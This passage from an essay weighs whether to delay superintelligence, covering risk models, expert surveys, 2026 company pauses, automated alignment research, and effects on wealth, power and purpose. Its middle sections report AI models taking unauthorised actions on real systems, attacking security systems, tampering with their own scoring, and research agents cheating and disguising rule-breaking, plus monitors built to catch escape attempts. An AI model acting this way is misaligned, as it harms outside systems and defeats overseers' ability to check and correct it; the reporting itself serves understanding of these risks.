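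Speed also loses its advantage if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from living with the ones we have. If each invention carries a fixed risk, inventing faster doesn't change the total risk, because the number of inventions is the same. If rushing makes each invention riskier, the total rises. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a number, ζ (zeta), to measure how sharply the yearly risk rises with speed. When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the risk per year and halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. When ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total by about 41 percent, and when it is 0.5, the total falls by about 29 percent.

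A good government can make speed safer in this case too, because faster progress gives it more reason to impose precautions. With the values of the main simulation, this raises the ζ at which speed becomes harmful from 1 to 5. But the higher threshold applies only once society has started to sacrifice consumption for safety, which is still about 25 years away in the simulation.

The economists also assume that policy is optimal, and admit that sufficiently bad policy could reverse their conclusion. Becoming rich enough to want more safety does not help if it happens after a powerful AI is launched. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that people may not recognise the danger before they have locked in such an AI's values, and that a lack of coordination could prevent them from acting even if they do.

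A contributor to the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggests that if humanity is at low risk now but faces a period of high risk ahead, it may be better to stop advancing technology than to go through that period. For someone who cares about the very long run, stopping forever is still a poor plan. At a risk of 0.01 percent a year, humanity would last 10,000 years on average. Going through a dangerous period that killed everyone 90 percent of the time, but otherwise led to a billion safe years, would give an average of about 100 million years. The low risk now is a much better reason to prepare before advancing than to stop forever, since even a century of preparation would carry only a 1 percent risk.

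This model gives little support to accelerationists who want fewer rules. According to the paper, the model is no argument against regulating risky technologies, because much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing strict regulation sooner. The paper adds that if Andreessen thinks we should never sacrifice much consumption for safety, he must have other reasons.

### How much consumption is worth dying for

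Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how to minimise risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk is worth taking for the benefits AI could bring. He adds up the well-being of everyone who will live, with some discounting of the future.

In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year people use it. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their average yearly consumption. Society should use AI until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the extra growth then no longer compensates for the danger. If γ is 1, society reaches that point after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk that everybody dies is one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57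 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the danger is 2 percent a year, society should not use AI at all.

People who consume different amounts would disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. When γ is 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only two and a half times her yearly consumption, so she would gain from using AI even at the 2 percent risk that the average American should refuse.

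In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction, at the moment they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
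| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because well-being has a ceiling and Americans are already fairly close to it. Longer life justifies much more risk because it directly offsets the risk of death.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for speed requires a γ above 1, because otherwise nobody survives in the long run. They use 1.5, and at that value Jones's formula limits the acceptable risk for faster growth alone to about 10 percent. With a γ that high, the people who grow rich enough to make the world safe should also refuse most gambles for more wealth.

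Caring more about the future has opposite effects in Jones's model, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if they double. The increase comes from a larger population, because Jones keeps the birth rate constant as people live longer. If the planet or the stars can support only a certain number of people, longer lives leave room for fewer births, and the total number of years lived stays the same. Someone who takes the person-affecting view would still have a strong reason to want longer lives, but someone who takes the impersonal view would lose most of that reason.

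Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, but says that waiting may be best. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, added pauses to the model. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### How the models compare

The models disagree less about ethics than about where the danger comes from.

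| Model | What it counts | What it assumes about risk | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2003) | All future lives, without discounting | Safety can improve during a delay, and waiting is safe | One percentage point of safety is worth over ten million years |
| Binder | Humanity's chance of a good long-term future | A yearly background risk and a single transition risk | Launch when another year of waiting adds as much danger as it removes |
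| Ord | Quality of life in every year until humanity ends | The end comes on a fixed date or at a stage of progress | Advancing everything helps only if the end stays put |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely | Mainly a yearly risk at each level of technology, with good policy | Faster progress usually makes survival more likely |
| Jones | Everyone's consumption and length of life, usually discounted | A risk from using AI, which waiting doesn't reduce | Wealth justifies little risk if γ is 2 or more, but longer life can justify much more |

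Launching a superintelligence is closer to Binder's single dangerous step than to a gradual passage through levels of technology. Under his rule, if the transition risk is 20 percent and would fall by a tenth each year, launching immediately is best only if the background risk of extinction is at least 2.6 percent a year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 93 percent chance of dying out within a century without superintelligence. An advocate of launching now who finds that too pessimistic has to argue that the transition risk is already very low, or that waiting would hardly reduce it.

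## Whether waiting makes the transition safer

Nobody can directly measure the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe, or how much another year of preparation would reduce it. The only evidence on the size of the risk is the estimates of people who have thought about it, which range from almost zero to almost certain. The evidence on the effect of waiting is slightly better, because in 2026 two leading AI companies stopped parts of their work and described what they did with the time.

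### Estimates of catastrophe

The 2023 survey in which AI experts gave an even chance of AI outperforming people by 2047 also asked about extinction. One version of the question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version, with a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean.

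Other respondents saw different wordings, one of which covered only the next hundred years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports that all three versions had a median of 5 or 10 percent, so the wording made little difference to the typical answer. About 68 percent of the experts thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad one.

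More recent samples are smaller or stranger:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 40–60% | 50.5% |
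| 241 AI language models, 2026 | The same question as the researchers | 10% | – |

The two groups of people with the highest estimates had chosen to attend a meeting about the danger, so their answers don't show that AI researchers in general have become more worried since 2023. The language models' estimates come from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The middle 90 percent of them lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the models learned from much of the same text and may just be repeating what people have published.

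Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at below 0.01 percent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, says 10 to 20 percent, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says 46 percent.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates refer to different outcomes and rest on different assumptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could stop short of extinction. The same paper reports that 38 percent of experts in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but they were asked to assume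 that AI would come to outperform people at every task.

Small disagreements about each step toward catastrophe can also multiply into a large disagreement about the overall risk. Suppose catastrophe requires that someone builds a superintelligence, that it has harmful goals, and that nobody can stop it. A person who gives these steps probabilities of 90, 80 and 80 percent gets an overall risk of 58 percent, while someone who gives them 50, 30 and 30 percent gets 4.5 percent.

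They may also disagree about what counts as evidence. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei distrusts predictions from first principles that AI will seek power, because in years of building AI systems he has often seen neat stories about their behaviour turn out wrong. Häggström replies that if this experience gives Amodei reason to expect the errors to favour humanity, he should explain that reason publicly. Häggström has a point, because an unreliable theory could be too optimistic as easily as too pessimistic. But Amodei is right that nobody has tested the theory on the kind of system it describes.

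The models of delay require the transition risk of a launch now, which none of these figures measures exactly. Survey respondents allow for the precautions they expect and for the chance that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. A researcher who expects ten years of careful preparation could answer 5 percent and still think a launch today would be far more dangerous.

Differences between risk estimates matter most to someone who takes the person-affecting view. If the risk from launching falls by 10 percent a year, launching at once is best in Bostrom's basic model when the risk is below about 19 percent, and waiting is best when it is higher. Launching is therefore best at the researchers' mean estimate of 16 percent, but waiting is best at an estimate of 25 percent. In Binder's impersonal model, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, waiting is best even when the risk from launching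 is 5 percent.

### What developers still don't know

People who favour waiting point out that alignment research is unfinished. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they want, but the reward is only a rough measure of it, so a system that fools the scorer may earn the same reward as one that solves the problem. Rendall and colleagues add that trainers can see what a system does but mostly not why, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

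AI systems took unauthorised actions several times in 2026. Besides the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems in four sets of cybersecurity tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup made this untrue.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. After more study, it concluded that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic calls this work "unsettled science" and gives that as a reason to pace AI development.

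The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, even though the evidence was in its own records the whole time. Developers evidently have not examined all the information they already have about their current systems, and a delay would give them time to do so.

These incidents are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to take over. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. In a simulated replay of the worst incident, newer Claude models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the model involved. But they did so only after stating that the situation was simulated, which was true this time, so the result may not carry over to real systems. The improvement also came while Anthropic was building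 more capable models, so it doesn't show that progress has to stop before models can become safer.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides the best evidence that haste itself causes harm. Much of an AI model's training takes place in "environments", which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat.

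To test how much such faults matter, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring, and it misbehaved more than it had before that training. So faulty environments can make a model dangerous, and Anthropic found a great many of them in a month of checking. Some still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. More reviewers might have found the faults without a freeze, but only if the company could hire and train them as fast as it was adding environments.

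### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped more of their work after the summer's incidents.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What it did before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trial-and-error training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Isolated the work more strictly and extended its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August | Set stricter safety and security requirements for the run |
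| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Added a monitor that watches for attempts to escape |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Until some time in August | Asked testers to isolate and watch the models |

Some work was still paused at the end of the summer. On 31 August, Anthropic was keeping some high-risk environments closed until people could review them or it could improve the monitor. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published a day later, says the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

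Independent reports agree on the outline of the pauses. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and better isolate its systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks, and its policy called for a pause in that case.

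OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If the monitors raise a highest-priority alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. Otherwise, they are expected to stop the work.

Astra then did well in OpenAI's tests. In one, researchers gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for Astra's better behaviour, so a two-week pause can't explain much of it. OpenAI also designed the test after the Hugging Face attack, and a model that doesn't repeat the last accident may still cause a new kind. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent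 success in aligning AI could make companies and governments complacent.

These pauses show that a pause can be useful and temporary, since companies stopped valuable work for a few weeks, fixed known problems and started again. The pauses are much weaker evidence about a long one, because the companies mostly used them for security engineering, where they knew what was wrong and largely knew how to fix it. A five-year pause would have to produce discoveries about how to control minds more capable than ours, and nobody can tell from two weeks spent improving isolation how quickly those discoveries would come.

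The two companies' pauses are also weak evidence about a general pause. Each company chose what to stop, kept other work going and needed nobody's permission to restart. Neither had to trust a rival or admit inspectors. The pauses were too short to show whether unused computing power would build up dangerously.

OpenAI said in August that much of its work with Astra was still on hold, and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. The pause had therefore interrupted some of the research that a pause is supposed to make time for, which favours people who doubt that pauses help.

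### Letting AI do the safety research

How much safety a year of waiting adds may depend more on who does the research than on the passage of time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of that research. The study came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, with a coauthor at Berkeley. It covered ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes to flatter them, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

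For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small AI model for about 30 minutes and shared the results with each other. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly made the small model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

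Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Raising a score from 60 to 70 percent, for example, closes a quarter of the gap. They combined the scores from several tests so that a method received a combined score of zero if even one test showed no improvement.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the reductions were far from complete. In the flattery runs that Chen and colleagues describe in most detail, the full system closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap.

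The agents also outperformed people, though the comparison wasn't fair. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven failures they addressed, the agents' best method did better than the best human one, and on average the agents overtook the humans after 6.4 hours. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

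In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on a safety audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The result suggests that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one, a step developers would need to repeat on the way to superintelligence.

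Advocates of speed can use the study to argue that safety research improves as AI does, so pausing AI progress would also slow that research. Opponents can answer that the agents already exist, so governments could halt the training of more capable models and set thousands of these agents to work on safety, at about $4 an hour each.

Both arguments are limited because the agents need a test that measures the failure, and the most worrying failures of 2026 were ones nobody had thought to test for. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in tasks that last for days, so researchers would get results slowly. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, where feedback is easier to get. If so, automating all research would widen the gap.

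Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules, and more capable agents might do this without getting caught.

### How a pause can go wrong

Even if researchers could use the extra time well, a pause might not give it to them in practice. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

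The best known of these arguments is the "overhang". If a pause stops developers from training larger models but chipmakers continue as before, unused computing power accumulates. Suppose the power available for the largest training run triples every year. After a two-year pause, the first new model could use nine times as much computing power as the last one before the pause. Without the pause, developers would have built an intermediate system first and had a year to learn from its mistakes.

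This is a good objection to a pause that ends all at once. It is much weaker if developers have to increase the size of their models in steps afterwards, or if the pause also covers chips. Companies would probably buy fewer chips anyway if they couldn't use them to build better models. Better algorithms are harder to hold back, since people can work on them without much equipment.

A pause may also come too early. For Bostrom's "safety windfall", researchers need an AGI to study, and the incidents of 2026 partly support him. Anthropic's tests found the worst behaviour in Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, which researchers could not have studied if development had stopped with the models of 2023. Bostrom adds that if an early pause seems pointless, people will be less willing to accept another one when it would be useful. But advocates of speed can say "not yet" at every stage, and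 developers may not recognise the right moment to pause until it has passed.

If only careful developers pause, others catch up. Bostrom thinks the best kind of pause is for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new law and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he says nobody clearly leads at present, and any lead is only a few months. On the assumptions in his main scenarios, the first 3.6 months of safety work on a finished AGI would reduce a 20 percent risk to about 14 percent. If safety research instead reduced the risk by 5 percent a year, the leader would give up its lead over the same period and lower the risk only to 19.7 percent.

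A government could enforce a longer pause, but it might exempt the military, which would move the most dangerous work to where outsiders can see it least. A worldwide ban could avoid that problem if every country obeyed it, but some might cheat, and a system strong enough to catch them might become oppressive. But rapid progress could also lead to oppression. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave roughly a 25 percent chance that fast AI progress would lead to two of today's eight largest democracies becoming authoritarian by 2040.

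Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. He compares the people deciding when to launch to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. They could extend the pause year after year, especially if they were healthy and had little to gain from hurrying. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, unless one developer or an international body controlled the timing.

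Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these problems, and a single pause could hardly have all of them. A pause that moves research to another country hasn't become a permanent worldwide ban, and if enforcement is strict enough to make a ban permanent, few developers will get ahead by ignoring it. The list is therefore more useful for designing a pause than for rejecting every pause. Bostrom also notes that calls for a pause might do good even if they fail, for example by persuading governments to spend more on safety.

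He suggests that the United States and China might agree to temporarily suspend large training runs if neither was ahead and both were about to build dangerous systems. Inspectors could check that their biggest data centres were idle. But an idle data centre can't run safety experiments either. To let that research continue, inspectors would have to tell it apart from ordinary training, which is much harder than checking that the machines are off.

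## Whether people would be better off, and who may decide

Even if developers avoid catastrophe, with or without a pause, and superintelligence does what its makers intend, it could leave most people worse off than they are now. Its owners might keep the gains, governments might stop needing their citizens, and people might find that nothing they do matters any more. Advocates answer all three worries, but their answer about money is much stronger than the one about power.

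### Who would own the gains

Some advocates, including Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) in *Life after work*, predict that full automation will make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive. They still think most people will be vastly better off, because people also get income from investments, property and government payments.

To see how both could happen, imagine 100 people who all earn the same wage and together have an income of 100. Wages make up 60 of this, about labour's share of American income over the past century. The other 40 goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings. Automation then raises total income to 1,000 but cuts total wages to 30, so the owners get 970.

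If all 100 people own equal shares of the capital, everyone's income rises from 1 to 10. If only ten people own it, the incomes of the other ninety fall from 0.6 to 0.3, even though the economy has grown tenfold. Geoffrey Hinton expects something like the second case. O'Neill and colleagues quote him as saying that AI will make "a few people much richer and most people poorer", which he blames on capitalism rather than AI.

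Yet a tax of about 3 percent on the owners' income, paid out equally to all 100 people, would restore everything the ninety had lost. A tax of 31 percent would make them more than five times as rich as before. Korinek (2022), an economist, holds that if wages fall far, avoiding mass misery will require either benefits like these or widely shared ownership of capital. There would be plenty of money for both, but it is uncertain whether governments would collect it.

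Barnett and colleagues think people would be better off. Rich countries spent less than a tenth of their income on pensions, health care and other support in the early twentieth century, and now spend between 15 and 35 percent. They argue that the wealthy would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they could stop redistribution. They calculate that a tenfold rise in American output and tax revenue could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. That would cost about $40 trillion, which is more than the American economy produces today but about an eighth of what it would produce then.

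This is good evidence that rich democracies can share wealth with their own citizens, but it is much less reassuring for a garment worker in Bangladesh, who can't vote in the countries where the owners of AI pay their taxes. Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing might starve, and call the risk small only for citizens of high-income democracies.

Wages may also hold up better than expected. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) considers goods that people value because a human provides them, such as a live concert. The number of machines per person can grow without limit, but the number of workers per person cannot exceed one. In one example, people value the first unit of machine-made goods ten times as highly as the first unit of human work, and value each further unit of either less. If there is one unit of each per person, workers receive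 9 percent of all income. Their share rises to 52 percent if machines make five units per person, and to 99 percent at ten units, because an additional machine-made unit is then worth almost nothing.

But the essay itself expects labour's share to fall toward zero in the long run. Enjoying human work takes time, and better machine-made entertainment will compete for that time. Someone who prefers driverless taxis may refuse a ride with a human driver even if it is free. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6 percent of American GDP, so work such as giving concerts would have to become a far larger part of the economy to support everyone. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas takes seriously the more hopeful possibility that human labour could survive even if machines made every commodity.

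### When nobody needs the citizens

Past redistribution took place while governments needed their people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this need, as much as voting, makes governments serve the public. A government funded by income tax has a reason to educate its taxpayers. One that relies on soldiers can't treat their families too badly, and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

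If AI systems do the work, the owners of AI pay the taxes, and the security forces consist of machines, those reasons weaken even while elections continue. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying, because a company that keeps human managers loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human generals fears losing to one with faster machines.

Redistribution solves the money problem but may weaken citizens' power over the government. The government now depends on citizens for revenue, but if everyone lived on a share of the profits from AI, they would depend on the government instead. The ninety workers in the example stay rich only as long as the government keeps collecting the 31 percent tax.

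Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable but have little say, and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so people struggle to afford necessities in what looks like a wealthy economy, though they might still have cheap virtual worlds and pleasant drugs. Barnett and colleagues list similar virtual worlds and drugs among their reasons to look forward to automation.

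*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. People must lose both their influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic way of regaining it. A fully automated economy in which voters could still change the rules wouldn't meet this test.

States that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing case, and both sides cite them. Barnett and colleagues point to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens enjoy minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. They expect humanity to live like the citizens, with machines in place of the migrants. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people there live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are fairly well off.

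Oil states often pay their citizens, but Qataris can't vote out their emir. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive easy money if they are in place before it arrives. *Position* likewise recommends that governments pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after people who no longer fund them.

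In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes a bleaker "thin veneer" view, on which nothing obliges governments and owners to provide a good life for people they don't need. One reply, from *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, is that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

The treatment of pensioners supports the reply. They do little paid work and almost never serve in armies, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets, partly because pensioners vote. However, their position is safer than ours might be. Working people expect to grow old, so they have a reason to protect pensions. The officials who pay out the money are also people, and every country's police have so far been able to refuse orders.

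Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, as American voters did when they rejected data centres. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of a singularity could cause major conflict before one arrives.

Jedlička is probably right that people wouldn't gradually lose power without a struggle. But they can struggle more effectively while strikes still cost their employers money, and organising takes time. If AI replaced most workers over thirty years, unions and parties could try one remedy after another, but over three years there might not be even one election. Someone who agrees with Jedlička therefore has a reason to want the change to come slowly.

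### Purpose when the problems are solved

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned that once people had solved the problem of scarcity, mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". A job gives many people structure and company as well as money. Korinek thinks governments might have reason to encourage work for those benefits even if nobody needed the output, though he expects that finding other ways to provide them would be better in the long run.

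Some evidence suggests that people can do without jobs. Oxford Uehiro, a philosophy blog, points out that younger and older people tend to be happier than people of working age. It suggests that retired people are content partly because their friends have retired too, so not working is no longer a sign of failure. If that is right, losing your job along with everyone else would hurt much less than losing it alone. But David Blanchflower, the economist whose research the blog cites, has since found that the pattern is disappearing because young people have become so unhappy. In *Back to the future*, Lindsey (2025) welcomes a future with far less paid employment as a liberation, while admitting that most writers present it as a calamity.

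Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) treats losing jobs as the easy part of the problem. He imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem and society is peaceful and fair. People would no longer need to exercise, because a pill would keep them fit, or to study, because a machine could put the knowledge into their brains. A robot might even be a better parent than a human. Anything people now do to get something else would be unnecessary.

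Bostrom answers that much would remain. People could feel intense pleasure, have rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves purposes by choosing goals that only their own effort can reach. A golfer who wants to finish the course in 72 strokes gains nothing from a machine that drops the ball in the hole. Other purposes would come from traditions and from other people. For example, a robot can't take your place if your grandmother wants to see you.

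Chess is evidence for his view, because more people play than ever even though computers have beaten the best players since 1997. His view is harder to defend when people want to be useful. A nurse who loves her job because patients would suffer without her can't get the same satisfaction from a game that imitates nursing. Häggström suspects that most readers will react to Bostrom's scenarios with "yuck".

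Most patients would rather be cured than stay sick so that doctors have a purpose. The loss of purpose is a real drawback of a singularity and perhaps a reason to let people adjust gradually, but it is a weak reason to refuse the cures.

### What would stay scarce

Even a superintelligence couldn't give everyone everything they want. In an article forthcoming in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues that AI cannot end scarcity, because people value some goods for their rank or rarity. Only one runner can win a race, and a painting that everyone could own wouldn't impress anybody. Rendall and colleagues cite him to dispute the hope that scarcity might largely stop causing conflict between countries.

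Forethought's essay lists other goods that would stay scarce, including natural beaches and historical artefacts. If a town has ten houses on the beach and everyone becomes ten times richer, the same ten families probably live there and the houses cost ten times as much. Some scarce goods are worth having mainly because rivals have less of them. If two companies in a lawsuit both spend ten times as much on lawyers, their chances of winning may not change. The same goes for spending on armies and advertising. Much of the new wealth could go to contests like these without making anyone better off.

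Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) make a more everyday version of the argument in *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it*. Competition for status might even keep some people employed, since having a human butler would signal status once every household has a robot.

All this counts against Altman's suggestion that abundant intelligence and energy could in theory give us anything else, but not against the more modest claim that people would be better off. A woman whose cancer is cured is better off even if everyone else's is cured too, and so is a family that can heat its home. The advocates' case is therefore strongest for health and basic needs, where one person's gain takes nothing from anyone else.

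### Present harms and promised futures

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the name TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements form one bundle with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that their members use visions of utopia and extinction to justify building unsafe systems. They say the same people neglect harms AI already causes, such as discrimination against minorities and damage to the environment. They direct this criticism both at people who fear superintelligence and at people who want it soon.

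The obvious reply to the TESCREAL critique is that the groups it lumps together disagree with one another. Ozy Brennan complains in *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a monolith, and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong says he has never met a cosmist. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes go further and call TESCREAL a conspiracy theory. Yudkowsky and Verdon both fit somewhere in the bundle, yet Yudkowsky wants to ban the machine that Verdon wants to build as fast as possible. Their shared ancestry is also no proof that either is wrong, since people with bad motives sometimes have good ideas.

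These answers do not refute the complaint about present harms. Almost any harm to people living now looks trivial beside an astronomical number of future lives, so someone who reasons this way could excuse nearly anything. However, the same reasoning mostly favours caution over haste. The complaint is also weaker against advocates who argue from deaths today, since those deaths are themselves a present harm.

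A promised benefit can justify accepting a loss, but it rarely justifies imposing that loss on someone else without compensation. If a data centre raises its neighbours' electricity bills, its owners could cover the increase this month, whatever they expect AI to achieve by 2040. Advocates who expect enormous benefits should find it easy to agree to such compensation.

People also don't have to choose between the two sets of worries. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) takes long-term risks seriously but calls for the debate to concentrate on making AI's developers and users accountable. The two camps often don't get along, and *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that they "despise each other". But a law that lets outsiders inspect AI systems could help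 both.

### Who may accept the risk

If a singularity might make people much better off or kill them, somebody has to decide whether to take the chance. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström observes that Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

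Häggström asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters knew a good deal about it. He doesn't think the rule that patients must agree before surgery simply applies to everyone on Earth, because nobody could ever build a railway if every person had a veto. In his reply to Bostrom, he calls more specifically for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

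He also warns that one agreement can't cover an endless series of risks. Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI. If developers took that to mean 2 percent for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Bostrom's remark that everyone will die if nobody builds superintelligence suggests the reply that people who block it are also deciding for others. A dying man who would gladly take the risk never agreed to wait, and he can't opt out of a ban, just as his neighbour can't opt out of a launch. If it is wrong to impose death on people without their consent, the reply goes, opponents may be doing that too.

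This argument has some force, because stopping a willing patient from getting treatment is worse than failing to invent one. But this treatment endangers everybody else. Suppose a factory could make a drug that would save the man's life, but might blow up the city while making it. He would have a strong claim to the city's help, but not a right to have the factory run without asking the residents. They would also have to take his life seriously when they voted.

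A majority vote is a reasonable way to decide when either choice will kill people who didn't agree to it. Children can't vote, however, and neither can future generations, who have the most to lose. Still, leaving the decision to a few companies probably wouldn't treat children any better.

A reader of Häggström's blog would accept a 1 percent risk of extinction for a 99 percent chance that everyone now and in the future lives a good life of 1,000 years. The reader thought voters in a referendum might do the same, and doubted that Häggström would like the result. Most decisions in history were made without a vote, as the reader also pointed out, but few of them could have killed everyone.

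### What the public says

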